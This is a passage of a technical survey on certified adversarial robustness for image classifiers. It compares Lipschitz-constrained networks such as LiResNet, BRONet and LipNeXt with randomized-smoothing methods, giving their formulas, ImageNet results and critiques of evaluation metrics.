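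Convolutions make this harder, because making the small kernel orthogonal does not make the whole convolution orthogonal. Several methods apply a Fourier transform, which turns a convolution into a separate matrix for each spatial frequency, and then make each matrix orthogonal. A 112 × 112 feature map has 12,544 frequencies, and therefore 12,544 matrices.

*An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* measures this overhead on a ResNet-34 with full-size ImageNet images. Cayley, a Fourier-based method, took 4.3 times as long to train as ordinary convolutions and used 4.1 times as much memory. SOC, which uses a series, took 4.9 times as long to train. It also took 8.6 times as long to make predictions, because it recalculates the series for every input, so even one forward pass can be slow. The paper's own method builds each kernel once per batch,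 so its overhead falls as batches grow, to 13% with 512 images. Orthogonal convolutions can therefore add little overhead, but this network's 26.3% certified accuracy was well below what others had already reached without strict orthogonality.

### LiResNet and BRONet

Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, obtained the first deterministic certificates on full-size ImageNet. They estimate the Lipschitz constant of each layer of their network, LiResNet, during training, rather than using exactly orthogonal convolutions. Their loss penalises the network when its margins are too small for the resulting bound.

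The main obstacle to scaling these networks was the residual block, the standard component of deep networks, which adds a correction g(x) to its input x. If g has a Lipschitz constant of K, the simple bound for the block is 1 + K. That bound is tight only when x and g(x) point in the same direction, which is unlikely with thousands of dimensions. If g(x) is as long as x but perpendicular to it, the block stretches x by a factor of √2, while the bound is 2. Over 18 such blocks, the bound grows to 262,144, but the true stretch is only 512.

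Each LiResNet block computes x + Conv(x), with activations placed between blocks rather than inside them. A block is therefore equivalent to a single convolution, so its Lipschitz constant is easy to estimate directly. With 18 blocks on CIFAR-10, LiResNet had 64.5% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, compared with 59.9% for a conventional residual network. A plain convolutional network of the same depth failed to train.

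Hu, Zou and colleagues also changed the loss. The earlier version trained the network against only the strongest wrong class for each image. With many classes, suppressing one often let another take its place. On TinyImageNet, the strongest wrong class changed between consecutive passes over the data for more than 30% of images early in training. The new loss, EMMA, raises every wrong class's score by as much as an attacker could gain for it within the target radius, up to the correct class's score, and trains the network to beat all the raised scores at once. This increased certified accuracy on TinyImageNet from 23.5% to 27.0% but made no real difference on CIFAR-10.

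On ImageNet, LiResNet reached 35.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) describes a later version with orthogonal dense layers and generated training images, which reached 38.3%.

BRONet, from Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, makes exact orthogonality cheaper with the formula

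W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

where V is an unconstrained matrix with fewer columns than rows. W reverses every direction that V's columns span and leaves the perpendicular directions alone. It is therefore a reflection, and computing it requires the inverse of only a small matrix. BRONet's loss also pays less attention to images that already have large margins, because Lai and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz network lacks the capacity to give every image a large one.

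BRONet has 86 million parameters and reaches 37.6% certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, or 40.7% with 2 million generated training images. Without generated images, it gained 2.3 points over a LiResNet. The loss accounted for 1.3 of those points, a different pooling layer for 0.5, and the new orthogonal convolutions for only 0.5.

### How LipNeXt works

BRONet still converts its weights at every training step and uses Fourier transforms for its convolutions. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, removed both. Their weight matrices start out orthogonal, and each training step rotates them:

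X_new = X · exp(A), where exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

The optimiser computes A from the gradient and the learning rate. Because A is skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A), the transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse. This makes exp(A) orthogonal, so multiplying X by it keeps X orthogonal. In two dimensions, exp(A) is a rotation by a small angle.

Computing the full matrix exponential is slow for matrices with thousands of rows. Large networks train best with small learning rates, which make A small, so the later terms of the exponential's power series add little. LipNeXt measures A by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It stops at the A² term if the norm is below 0.05, at A³ if it is below 0.25 and at A⁴ if it is below 1, and computes the full exponential only for larger norms. At a norm of 0.05, the first omitted term has a norm of at most about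 0.00002.

Such errors still build up over thousands of steps, so at the end of each pass through the data the optimiser replaces every weight matrix with the nearest exactly orthogonal one. At regular intervals, it also undoes half of the change made over the last several steps, which steadies training. Leaving out either measure lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by a little under one point.

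LipNeXt has no convolutions. At each position in the image, the network holds a list of features. It moves one sixteenth of them one position up, and equal shares down, left and right, and leaves the other three quarters in place. Orthogonal matrices then mix the features at each position, which combines information from neighbouring positions. A whole block computes

Z = σ( M Rᵀ S( R(X + p) ) + b )

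where S is the shift, R and M are orthogonal matrices, p is a learned signal that marks positions, and b is an offset. The activation σ takes the absolute value of three quarters of the features and leaves the rest alone. No part of the block can lengthen a change to its input.

The reason for using shifts is a theorem about convolutions that treat each feature separately and wrap around at the image's edges. Such a convolution preserves the length of every input only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. That kernel just shifts the picture, possibly reversing its sign, so learning a more complicated one would gain nothing.

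The convolution turns an image with a single bright pixel into a copy of the kernel at that place. Two images with different bright pixels are perpendicular, and the convolution keeps them perpendicular because it is linear and preserves length. The kernel must therefore be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If it had several non-zero entries, some shifted copy would overlap the original so that only the copy's first non-zero entry met the original's last. The product of those two entries is not zero, so the copies would not be perpendicular. The kernel can therefore have only one non-zero entry.

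This argument assumes that the kernel is small compared with the image, so that copies don't also overlap by wrapping around the edge. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson omit this condition, and their own proof skips a step. The condition is needed because, on a ring of three pixels, the weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 preserve length but are not a shift. The gap does not affect LipNeXt's certificates, because shifts preserve length on images of any size.

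LipNeXt's certified accuracy depends on the proportion of features it shifts. On CIFAR-10, it was 73.2% with a quarter of the features shifted, 67.4% with all of them shifted and 53.6% with none.

### Results on ImageNet

The developers trained separate networks for the two radii, so each certified accuracy has its own clean accuracy. Dashes mark results that nobody reported.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean (36/255) | Certified at 36/255 | Clean (radius 1) | Certified at 1 |
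|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% | 23.0% | 14.2% |
| LiResNet, improved | 83 million | yes | 49.0% | 38.3% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

(The LipNeXt paper gives LiResNet's clean accuracy at radius 1 as 18.8%, but in the original results that is its accuracy under PGD.)

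The largest LipNeXt has about 23 times as many parameters as the best BRONet and beats it by 4.7 points in clean accuracy but only 0.5 points in certified accuracy. LipNeXt was trained without generated images, and it beats the BRONet trained without them by 3.6 points in certified accuracy. The 8.2-point gain at radius 1 is over LiResNet, a much smaller network from 2023.

Radius 1 is the more meaningful of the two for ImageNet. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 picture from 32 to 224 pixels square multiplies the ℓ2 length of the same visible change by seven, which turns 36/255 into about 1. This is why Hu, Zou and colleagues chose radius 1 for ImageNet. Under this conversion, LipNeXt's 22.4% on ImageNet is the counterpart of its 73.2% on CIFAR-10.

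Training has become faster. The billion-parameter LipNeXt takes 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight H100 chips, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet, which has less than a tenth as many parameters. This is partly because LipNeXt trains stably in bfloat16, a fast number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. LiResNet sometimes overflowed in that format, and BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, so it can't make full use of low-precision hardware.

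### Width, depth and the number of classes

To test the effect of size, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained LipNeXt on 400 randomly chosen ImageNet classes and certified its robustness at radius 1. One measure of a network's size is its width, the number of features at each position.

| Layers | Width | Approximate parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
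| 32 | 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 32 | 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| 8 | 2,048 | 64 million | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| 16 | 2,048 | 128 million | 43.5% | 24.7% |
| 64 | 2,048 | 512 million | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| 128 | 2,048 | 1 billion | 47.5% | 26.8% |

Doubling the parameter count by widening the network added between 1.6 and 2.0 points of certified accuracy each time, with no sign of slowing. Extra depth helped less. Going from 32 to 64 layers added 0.7 points, and going from 64 to 128 added nothing.

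It is doubtful, though, that the last doubling of depth brought no gain. In a separate comparison of networks with 1 billion parameters, the paper lists 50.1% clean and 28.9% certified accuracy for the same depth of 128 layers and width of 2,048. If those figures are right, the last doubling added two points. Whichever figures are right, the network with 32 layers and twice the width did better with the same number of parameters.

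Adding classes lowered certified accuracy by more than adding parameters raised it. When the billion-parameter network was trained on all 1,000 classes instead of 400, its certified accuracy at radius 1 fell from 30.0% to 21.1%. LiResNet's clean and certified accuracy had also each fallen by about 30 points when the number of ImageNet classes rose from 100 to 1,000, while an ordinarily trained version lost only about 10.

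On the full dataset, doubling LipNeXt from 1 to 2 billion parameters raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by 0.9 percentage points. If each further doubling added as much, reaching 50% would take about ten more doublings, to roughly 2 trillion parameters. Two networks are too few for a reliable forecast, but the result gives little reason to expect that size alone will close the gap.

LipNeXt's best clean accuracy, 57.0%, is almost 20 points below that of a standard ResNet-50 with about 26 million parameters. The version for ℓ2 radius 1 misclassifies 59% of unaltered photographs, and a guarantee at that radius covers ℓ∞ changes only up to about a sixth of the usual budget. AdvXL's ViT-g/14, with half as many parameters as LipNeXt, kept 70.4% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks of radius 2, though without a guarantee.

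A tighter certificate would not recover much of the lost accuracy. LiResNet had 18.8% accuracy under PGD at radius 1 and 14.2% certified accuracy, so at most 4.6 points of its robustness went uncertified. Most of the loss comes from training for large margins. Hu, Zou and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's labels make such margins harder to achieve, because many photographs show several objects and the network must favour one of them by a wide margin. They also cite a theoretical result that a smooth classifier can need *d* times as many parameters as an unconstrained one, where *d* is the number of input values.

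Vision transformers, the most successful architecture for large models, are also ruled out because they rely on attention, which has no finite Lipschitz constant. Attention multiplies features by each other, so an input change of a given size can change the output by any amount. Hu, Zou and colleagues tried several substitutes for attention that have a finite constant, but none came close to LiResNet. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues still knew of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

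### The case for deterministic guarantees

Randomized smoothing can certify more images, but its guarantees are statistical. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson object that it wrongly certifies some vulnerable images, typically below 0.1%, which they consider unacceptable for security-critical uses. Reducing that risk means running the classifier on more noisy copies of each image, and smoothing already needs thousands or tens of thousands of forward passes per image. Researchers therefore often test it on no more than 1,000 images.

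The objection about compute is the stronger one. A false-certificate rate of 0.1% matters little compared with a 43% error rate on ordinary photographs. At nearly the same radius, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) report in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* that smoothing reaches 56.08% certified accuracy on ImageNet with 2,000 passes per image.

Deterministic certificates can also be wrong in practice, because the theorems assume exact values and computers round. Brau and colleagues note that the power method, the usual way of estimating a layer's constant, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. They also describe an examination that found flaws in the reference code for GloRo, the training method on which LiResNet builds. The flaws let a model certify 98.42% of handwritten-digit test images at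 a radius of 1.58, even though attacks succeeded within that radius. LipNeXt doesn't need the power method, but it uses low-precision arithmetic, so its guarantee depends on rounding throughout the network.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson leave training on web-scale collections of captioned images to future work. There are good reasons to try it. AdvXL's largest gains came with such data, and 2 million generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 3.1 points. Growing LipNeXt from one billion to two billion parameters added less than a third as much at the same radius. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, enlarging LipNeXt past a certain size reduced its certified accuracy until its developers added generated images. With those images, a 512-million-parameter version reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255 on CIFAR-10.

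Evidence is mixed on how much certified accuracy would improve with more data. Brau and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 experiment in which each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified accuracy, whereas Altstidl and colleagues found that the gains nearly stopped at about a million generated images. Neither experiment used web photographs or a network close to LipNeXt's size.

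## Can randomized smoothing certify large pretrained classifiers?

Randomized smoothing gets its guarantee from random noise that the defender adds to the image. The proof doesn't depend on the network's layers, so the network can be any size that the defender has enough compute to run many times. Interval bound propagation and Lipschitz-bounded networks get their guarantees from the network's structure, so developers have to design and train the network around the proof.

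### The smoothed classifier and its guarantee

The method starts with any base classifier f, which returns one class for each image. The smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise η to every colour value and returns the class that f would choose most often:

g(x) = the class c with the highest P( f(x + η) = c ),  η ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each colour value. At σ = 0.5, it is half the range from black to full brightness, so the picture looks as if it were covered in heavy television static.

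Let p_A be the probability that f returns the most common class on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g gives the same answer for every image within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33. Since p_B can be at most 1 − p_A, most implementations use the simpler bound R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If a network classifies 90% of noisy copies as "tabby cat" at σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.64, rising to 1.16 at 99%.

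The proof looks for the worst network that fits the known facts. Suppose that all we know about f is that it answers "cat" for a share p_A of the noise cloud around x. An attacker moves the image by δ, and the whole cloud moves with it. Which f would lose the most "cat" answers? By an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, it is a network that answers "cat" on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ and something else on the other side. To contain a share p_A of the cloud, the "cat" side must extend σΦ⁻¹(p_A) beyond x in the attacker's direction. After the move, its share is

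Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Every other network with the same p_A does at least as well. The bound is also tight, because this worst network really does change its answer just beyond the radius. Nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A and p_B alone.

The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a 224×224 image has an ℓ2 length of about 194, while the certified radius is around 1. Nearly all of the noise is perpendicular to the attacker's change. The formula for the certified radius uses only σ, the standard deviation of the noise along any single direction.

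Like Lipschitz networks, smoothed classifiers have a known Lipschitz constant. For each class, Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 change to the image. This bound holds for any network, including transformers, for which attention rules out a useful Lipschitz constant without smoothing.

### How the certification procedure works

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues' procedure has four steps:

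1. Run f on a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most common answer as the candidate class.
2. Run f on a fresh, much larger set of n noisy copies and count how often it returns the candidate.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p_A from that count. The bound may be too high with a probability of at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

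The first two steps use separate samples because choosing the winning class and measuring its share on the same copies would bias the estimate upwards. If 9,900 of 10,000 copies agree, the bound on p_A is about 98.65%, which gives a radius of about 1.11 at σ = 0.5. A true share of 99% would give a radius of about 1.16.

Even if all n copies agree, the best available lower bound on p_A is α^(1/n), which is below 1 and approaches it slowly as n grows. The table shows the largest possible radius at σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, and the ℓ∞ change that radius would cover on a 224×224 image.

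| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p_A | Certified ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ change covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 | 0.49/255 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 1.23 | 0.81/255 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 1.60 | 1.05/255 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 1.91 | 1.25/255 |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 copies takes ten times as much compute and adds about 0.3 to the radius. The only practical way to certify much larger changes is to raise σ, which makes the pictures harder to recognise.

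The simpler formula also misses some certificates because it groups all the other classes together, so it has to abstain when p_A is below one half. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the original formula with p_B can still certify such images. If the top class has 45% of the votes and no other class has more than 10%, the certified radius at σ = 0.5 is about 0.29. The difference between the formulas matters most with heavy noise, which spreads the votes over many classes.

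### Predicting costs less than certifying

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with a ResNet-50 on one graphics card, using 100,000 noisy copies of the image. They therefore certified a sample of only 500 test images. *RRISE* (2026) notes that certifying all 50,000 validation images at this rate takes more than 1,500 hours on one card.

The smoothed classifier can make a prediction without a certificate using far fewer noisy copies of the image. It takes a vote across the copies and abstains if a statistical test finds that the winning class's lead could be due to chance. With 100 copies, each prediction took 0.15 seconds, accuracy was 65%, and the classifier abstained on 12% of ImageNet images. The abstention rate fell to 4% with 1,000 copies and 1% with 10,000.

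Measuring the radius doesn't change how robust the smoothed classifier is, so a service can predict from a few noisy samples per image and certify a test set once to learn how robust the classifier is in general. But a radius for one particular upload requires the full sampling run. When predictions use few samples, an attacker inside the certified radius can also push the vote close to a tie and make the classifier abstain, which the certificate doesn't rule out. The service would then need some other way to handle the image.

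The error rate α applies to each run separately. Someone who resubmits an image a thousand times gets a thousand fresh draws of noise, and at α = 0.001 one of those runs could give a wrong answer. Lowering α to one in a million fixes this and only doubles the number of noisy copies needed for the same bound when every copy gets the same label.

### Training networks to recognise noisy images

Because the theorem makes no assumptions about f, smoothing reached full-size ImageNet years before the deterministic methods. The first version, PixelDP, derived its guarantee from differential privacy, a theory of how much a random procedure can reveal about its input. PixelDP certified 16% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5. Cohen and colleagues raised this to 49% with a tighter bound and a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images.

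The base classifier still has to recognise noisy photographs, which ordinary networks can't do, so Cohen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the training images at the same σ they used for certification. This is a form of data augmentation, so training takes about as much compute as usual. It also doesn't restrict the functions the network can learn, whereas training for narrow intervals or large Lipschitz margins does.

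Salman, Yang and colleagues, in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, added adversarial training in 2019. Their attack aims at the smoothed classifier. It draws m noise samples, averages the probability that the network gives to the correct class, and adjusts the image to lower that average:

maximise −log( (1/m) Σᵢ F(x′ + ηᵢ)_y ) over images x′ within the budget

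where F gives the network's class probabilities and y is the correct class. An earlier attack had averaged the loss instead. The average loss can rise a great deal because of a few copies on which the network is confidently wrong, while most of the votes stay correct. Lowering the average probability requires damage to many copies at once. The network then trains on noisy versions of the resulting adversarial examples.

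Adversarial training makes the base classifier's predictions more consistent under noise, but the certificate still comes from counting those predictions over noisy copies of the image. With the same ResNet-50 architecture, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 12% to 20% at radius 3. Adversarially training the base classifier without noise gave noticeably worse certificates. Training with noise uses up to eight noise samples per image, so each attack step can take eight times as much computation as a step of ordinary adversarial training.

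### Removing the noise before classification

Both methods require a specially trained classifier, which is inconvenient for a company that already has a good one. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead puts a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of an unmodified classifier. The theorem applies to the pair as a single base classifier, so the guarantee is unchanged.

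The denoiser has to remove only the Gaussian noise that the defender added, and that noise has a known distribution. It does not have to find or undo the attacker's change, which could take any form. (Diffusion purification without noise certificates does rely on removing the attacker's change, and so has no such guarantee.)

Salman and colleagues first trained the denoiser to reproduce the clean image, then fine-tuned it so that the classifier would give the same answer on the denoised image as on the clean one. Fine-tuning needs the classifier's gradients, so when they could only query the classifier, they used other public networks as substitutes. At radius 0.5, the certified accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 rose from 4% to 33% with access to its gradients and to 31% without. At radius 1, the ResNet-50 reached only 14%, well below a network trained with noise. They also applied the same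 method to image classification services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, showed that the weak point had been the denoiser. They replaced it with a public diffusion model, which had already learned to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths. During training, such a model sees images of the form

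x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · noise

where t is a timestep and α_t falls as the noise grows. To use the model for smoothing, the defender finds the timestep at which (1 − α_t)/α_t = σ², multiplies the noisy image by √α_t and asks the model for its estimate of the clean picture. This takes one denoising step per copy instead of the hundreds used to generate images. One step also gave better accuracy than many, probably because later steps add fresh noise and fill in details that may not match the original.

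Carlini and colleagues used a 552-million-parameter diffusion model to remove noise from images and BEiT, a transformer with 305 million parameters and 88.6% clean accuracy, to classify them. They did not retrain either model. Using 10,000 noisy copies of each of 1,000 ImageNet images, they achieved a certified accuracy of 71.1% at radius 0.5, about 14 percentage points above the best earlier result.

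| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best earlier certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71.1% | 82.8% | 57.0% |
| 1.0 | 54.3% | 77.1% | 44.6% |
| 1.5 | 38.1% | 77.1% | 39.8% |
| 2.0 | 29.5% | 60.0% | 30.4% |
| 3.0 | 13.1% | 60.0% | 23.4% |

Clean accuracy falls in steps because the table uses three noise levels (σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0). With 10,000 noisy copies, σ = 0.25 can certify a radius of at most 0.8 and σ = 0.5 at most 1.6, even if every copy gets the same label, so a radius of 2 requires σ = 1. A guarantee at radius 0.5 lowers clean accuracy by almost 6 points, while one at radius 2 lowers it by almost 29. Carlini and colleagues describe the method as the best up to radius 2, but in their own comparison a specially trained network does slightly better at 1.5 and 2.

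Even so, the results are far better than those of deterministic certificates. At radius 1, the smoothed system has 54.3% certified and 77.1% clean accuracy, compared with 22.4% and 41.0% for the largest LipNeXt. It benefits directly from large pretrained models, and swapping in a better classifier or denoiser requires no new proof. But each noisy copy has to pass through 857 million parameters, more than thirty times as many as in a ResNet-50.

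The headline radius is also small. In ℓ∞, it covers changes of only a third of one brightness step.

### Adapting the classifier to denoised images

A denoised image equals the original plus σ times the error in the diffusion model's estimate of the noise, so it is never quite the original. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, measured this difference on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that it grew as σ rose. The result is "covariate shift", meaning that the classifier receives inputs unlike those it learned from, because it was not trained on images containing a denoiser's errors.

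Carlini and colleagues had already fine-tuned a classifier on images that were corrupted with random noise and then denoised. Hedayatnia and colleagues also draw random noise, but they adjust it by one gradient step to raise the classifier's loss on the denoised image, then fine-tune on the result. Certification still uses ordinary random noise, so the guarantee is as sound as before.

They tested this on ImageNet with BEiT-v2, a smaller classifier with 87 million parameters. The next table compares their three versions with the two networks trained without a denoiser. Clean accuracy again depends on the noise level used at each radius.

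| Method | Certified at 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 | At 3.0 | Clean (version for 0.5) | Clean (version for 3.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, noise training | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 12% | 67% | 44% |
| ResNet-50, noise and adversarial training | 56% | 45% | 38% | 28% | 20% | 65% | 40% |
| Diffusion denoiser, unmodified BEiT-v2 | 62% | 54% | 40% | 30% | 13% | 73% | 59% |
| Diffusion denoiser, BEiT-v2 fine-tuned with random noise | 68% | 59% | 49% | 39% | 22% | 76% | 67% |
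| Diffusion denoiser, BEiT-v2 fine-tuned with worst-case noise | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% | 29% | 79% | 68% |

Fine-tuning improved both clean and certified accuracy, with the largest gains at the larger radii where the unmodified system had been weakest. The exact size of the gains is uncertain because the last three rows come from only 100 images. At that sample size, a result of 64% has a standard error of nearly 5 points, and the one-point lead at radius 2 is a difference of one image. The gains still suggest that much of the accuracy lost at high noise came from a mismatch between two pretrained models, which developers can correct without enlarging either one.

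### Choosing the noise level for each image

Using a single σ for every image is a compromise, because some images remain recognisable under heavy noise and could have a large certified radius, while others need light noise to get any certificate. Choosing σ for each image could avoid this compromise, but the certificate may then be invalid because the attacker's perturbation might change the σ chosen. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) gives a counterexample in which an earlier method of this kind certifies a radius far larger than the true one.

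*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) solves this by certifying the choice of σ as well. One smoothed classifier picks a noise level from a short list, and a second uses that level to pick the class. The first certificate guarantees that σ stays the same within a radius R_σ, and the second gives a radius R_c for the class at that σ. An attack smaller than both radii cannot change σ, so the ordinary theorem applies and the combined radius is the smaller of the two. Splitting the failure probability between the two stages keeps the total at α. Sun and colleagues also checked their proofs in Lean, a computer proof system.

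On CIFAR-10, certification took 22.6 seconds per image instead of 14.1, or 60% longer. On ImageNet, the first stage chose between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1:

| Method | Certified at 0 | At 0.5 | At 1.0 | At 1.5 | At 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale, an earlier method with several noise levels | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
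| Dual smoothing with a fine-tuned classifier | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Sun and colleagues report that dual smoothing improves on Multiscale by a relative 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1 and 1.5, or 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. The plain σ = 0.5 system, without fine-tuning, still beats dual smoothing at every radius up to 1.5, and fixed σ = 1 beats it at radius 2. Dual smoothing is useful for someone who wants a single system with some protection at all these radii, but on ImageNet it does not yet beat setting the noise for one chosen radius.

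### Denoising in many steps

Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, generate an image from pure noise over 20 steps, pulling it slightly towards the input at each step. Random noise limits how much information about the input each pull uses. The method tracks the total using differential privacy and stops the pulls once they have together used as much information as a single noisy copy at level σ, so Cohen and colleagues' formula for the radius still applies.

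On 250 ImageNet images, the share certified at radius 0 rose from 38.4% to 46.8% at σ = 1.5 and from 26.8% to 32.0% at σ = 2, but fell from 62.0% to 60.4% at σ = 1. Radius 0 means only that the correct class had a provable majority of the votes. These figures use five votes, so the method finishes the picture five times from the same starting information and takes the majority answer. With one vote, the gains shrink to 2.4 points at σ = 1.5 and 0.8 points at σ = 2. DensePure, an older multi-step method, reached 45.6% and 31.2% at the same noise levels with five votes, so most of the improvement seems to come from voting rather than from adaptive guidance. Computation was already the main drawback of smoothing, and the additional denoising steps multiply it for every noisy copy.

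### Can an analytic approximation replace sampling?

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, try to avoid running the network on thousands of noisy copies. Their method needs one forward pass, plus the gradients of the network's internal features with respect to the image. It then works as follows:

1. Assume that the features change in a straight line as noise enters the image. Gaussian noise in the image then gives roughly Gaussian noise in the class scores, with a spread that the gradients determine.
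2. Replace this Gaussian with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1. The conversion formula is called the Laplace bridge.
3. Draw 100,000 lists of class probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution, which is cheap, and count how often the leading class comes first.
4. Compute a confidence bound from the count and insert it in Cohen and colleagues' formula.

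On ImageNet, certification time per image fell from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds. On a Raspberry Pi, certifying a CIFAR-10 image with a compact network took 1.4 seconds instead of 691. Lin and colleagues report 58.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.5 and 46.5% at radius 1 for an ImageNet transformer trained without noise.

These percentages are not certificates in the sense used so far. The straight-line assumption is reasonable for small changes, but noise at σ = 0.5 moves an image half as far as the distance from an all-black picture to an all-white one. A network's gradient at the original image is a poor guide to its behaviour that far away. If a network's features are perfectly flat around an image but change completely a short distance away, its gradient at the image is zero. The approximation would then predict almost no variation and could return a large radius for an answer that a tiny change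 can overturn. PGD fails under gradient masking for the same reason.

The confidence bound doesn't account for this, because it covers only the error from drawing a limited number of Dirichlet samples. Drawing more samples makes the estimate of the approximation more precise but doesn't bring the approximation closer to the network. Lin and colleagues prove that the Dirichlet distribution is close to the distribution it replaces when the class scores vary little. But their theorem applies only after the straight-line step and doesn't bound the error from that step, and the certified radius includes no allowance for either error.

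In the paper's own comparison, direct sampling of a network trained without noise certified 0.4% of ImageNet images at radius 0, while the new method certified 67.0%, also without noise training. If both figures describe the same network, the sampling result means that most of the majorities claimed by the new method don't exist. If the networks differ, we can't tell from the comparison what the new method adds.

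Learned shortcuts have a similar problem. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) trains a second network to predict the vote counts, but its predicted radius was too large for about a fifth of test images, by roughly 27% to 37% on average.

There are sounder ways to save time. A 2024 method by Václav Voráček keeps the statistical guarantee but uses better confidence bounds to reduce the sampling needed. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, it took 24.9 seconds per image instead of 123.5, and its certified accuracy stayed within half a point of standard sampling at every radius. Zargarbashi and colleagues openly weaken the guarantee, so that it holds on average over images instead of for each one. That may be acceptable to a service that cares about its overall error rate.

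### Why average certified radius is misleading

Many smoothing papers summarise their results with the average certified radius, which is the mean radius over all test images, counting misclassified images as 0. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) proved in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius.

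A classifier that answers "tabby cat" for every picture can have a high average certified radius. Noise never changes its answer, so the defender can use any noise level σ. With σ = 1,000 and 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, each certificate has a radius of about 3,800. The answer is right for one ImageNet picture in a thousand, so the average radius is about 3.8 when wrong answers count as zero. This is higher than any useful ImageNet classifier could reach at the noise levels in use.

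With real classifiers, the measure also gives more weight to easy images. At σ = 0.5, raising p_A from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.38 to an image's radius. Raising it from 50% to 60% on a harder image adds only 0.13, even though that image had no certificate before. Sun and colleagues found that existing training methods improved the average but consistently made networks less robust on hard images. They then reached the best average certified radius on CIFAR-10 with a training method that discarded hard images. The average also depends on the number of noisy copies, which sets the maximum radius for the easiest images.

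Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the whole distribution of p_A over the test images. Reporting clean accuracy and certified accuracy at several stated radii also avoids the worst of these problems.

### Why smoothing gives so little ℓ∞ protection

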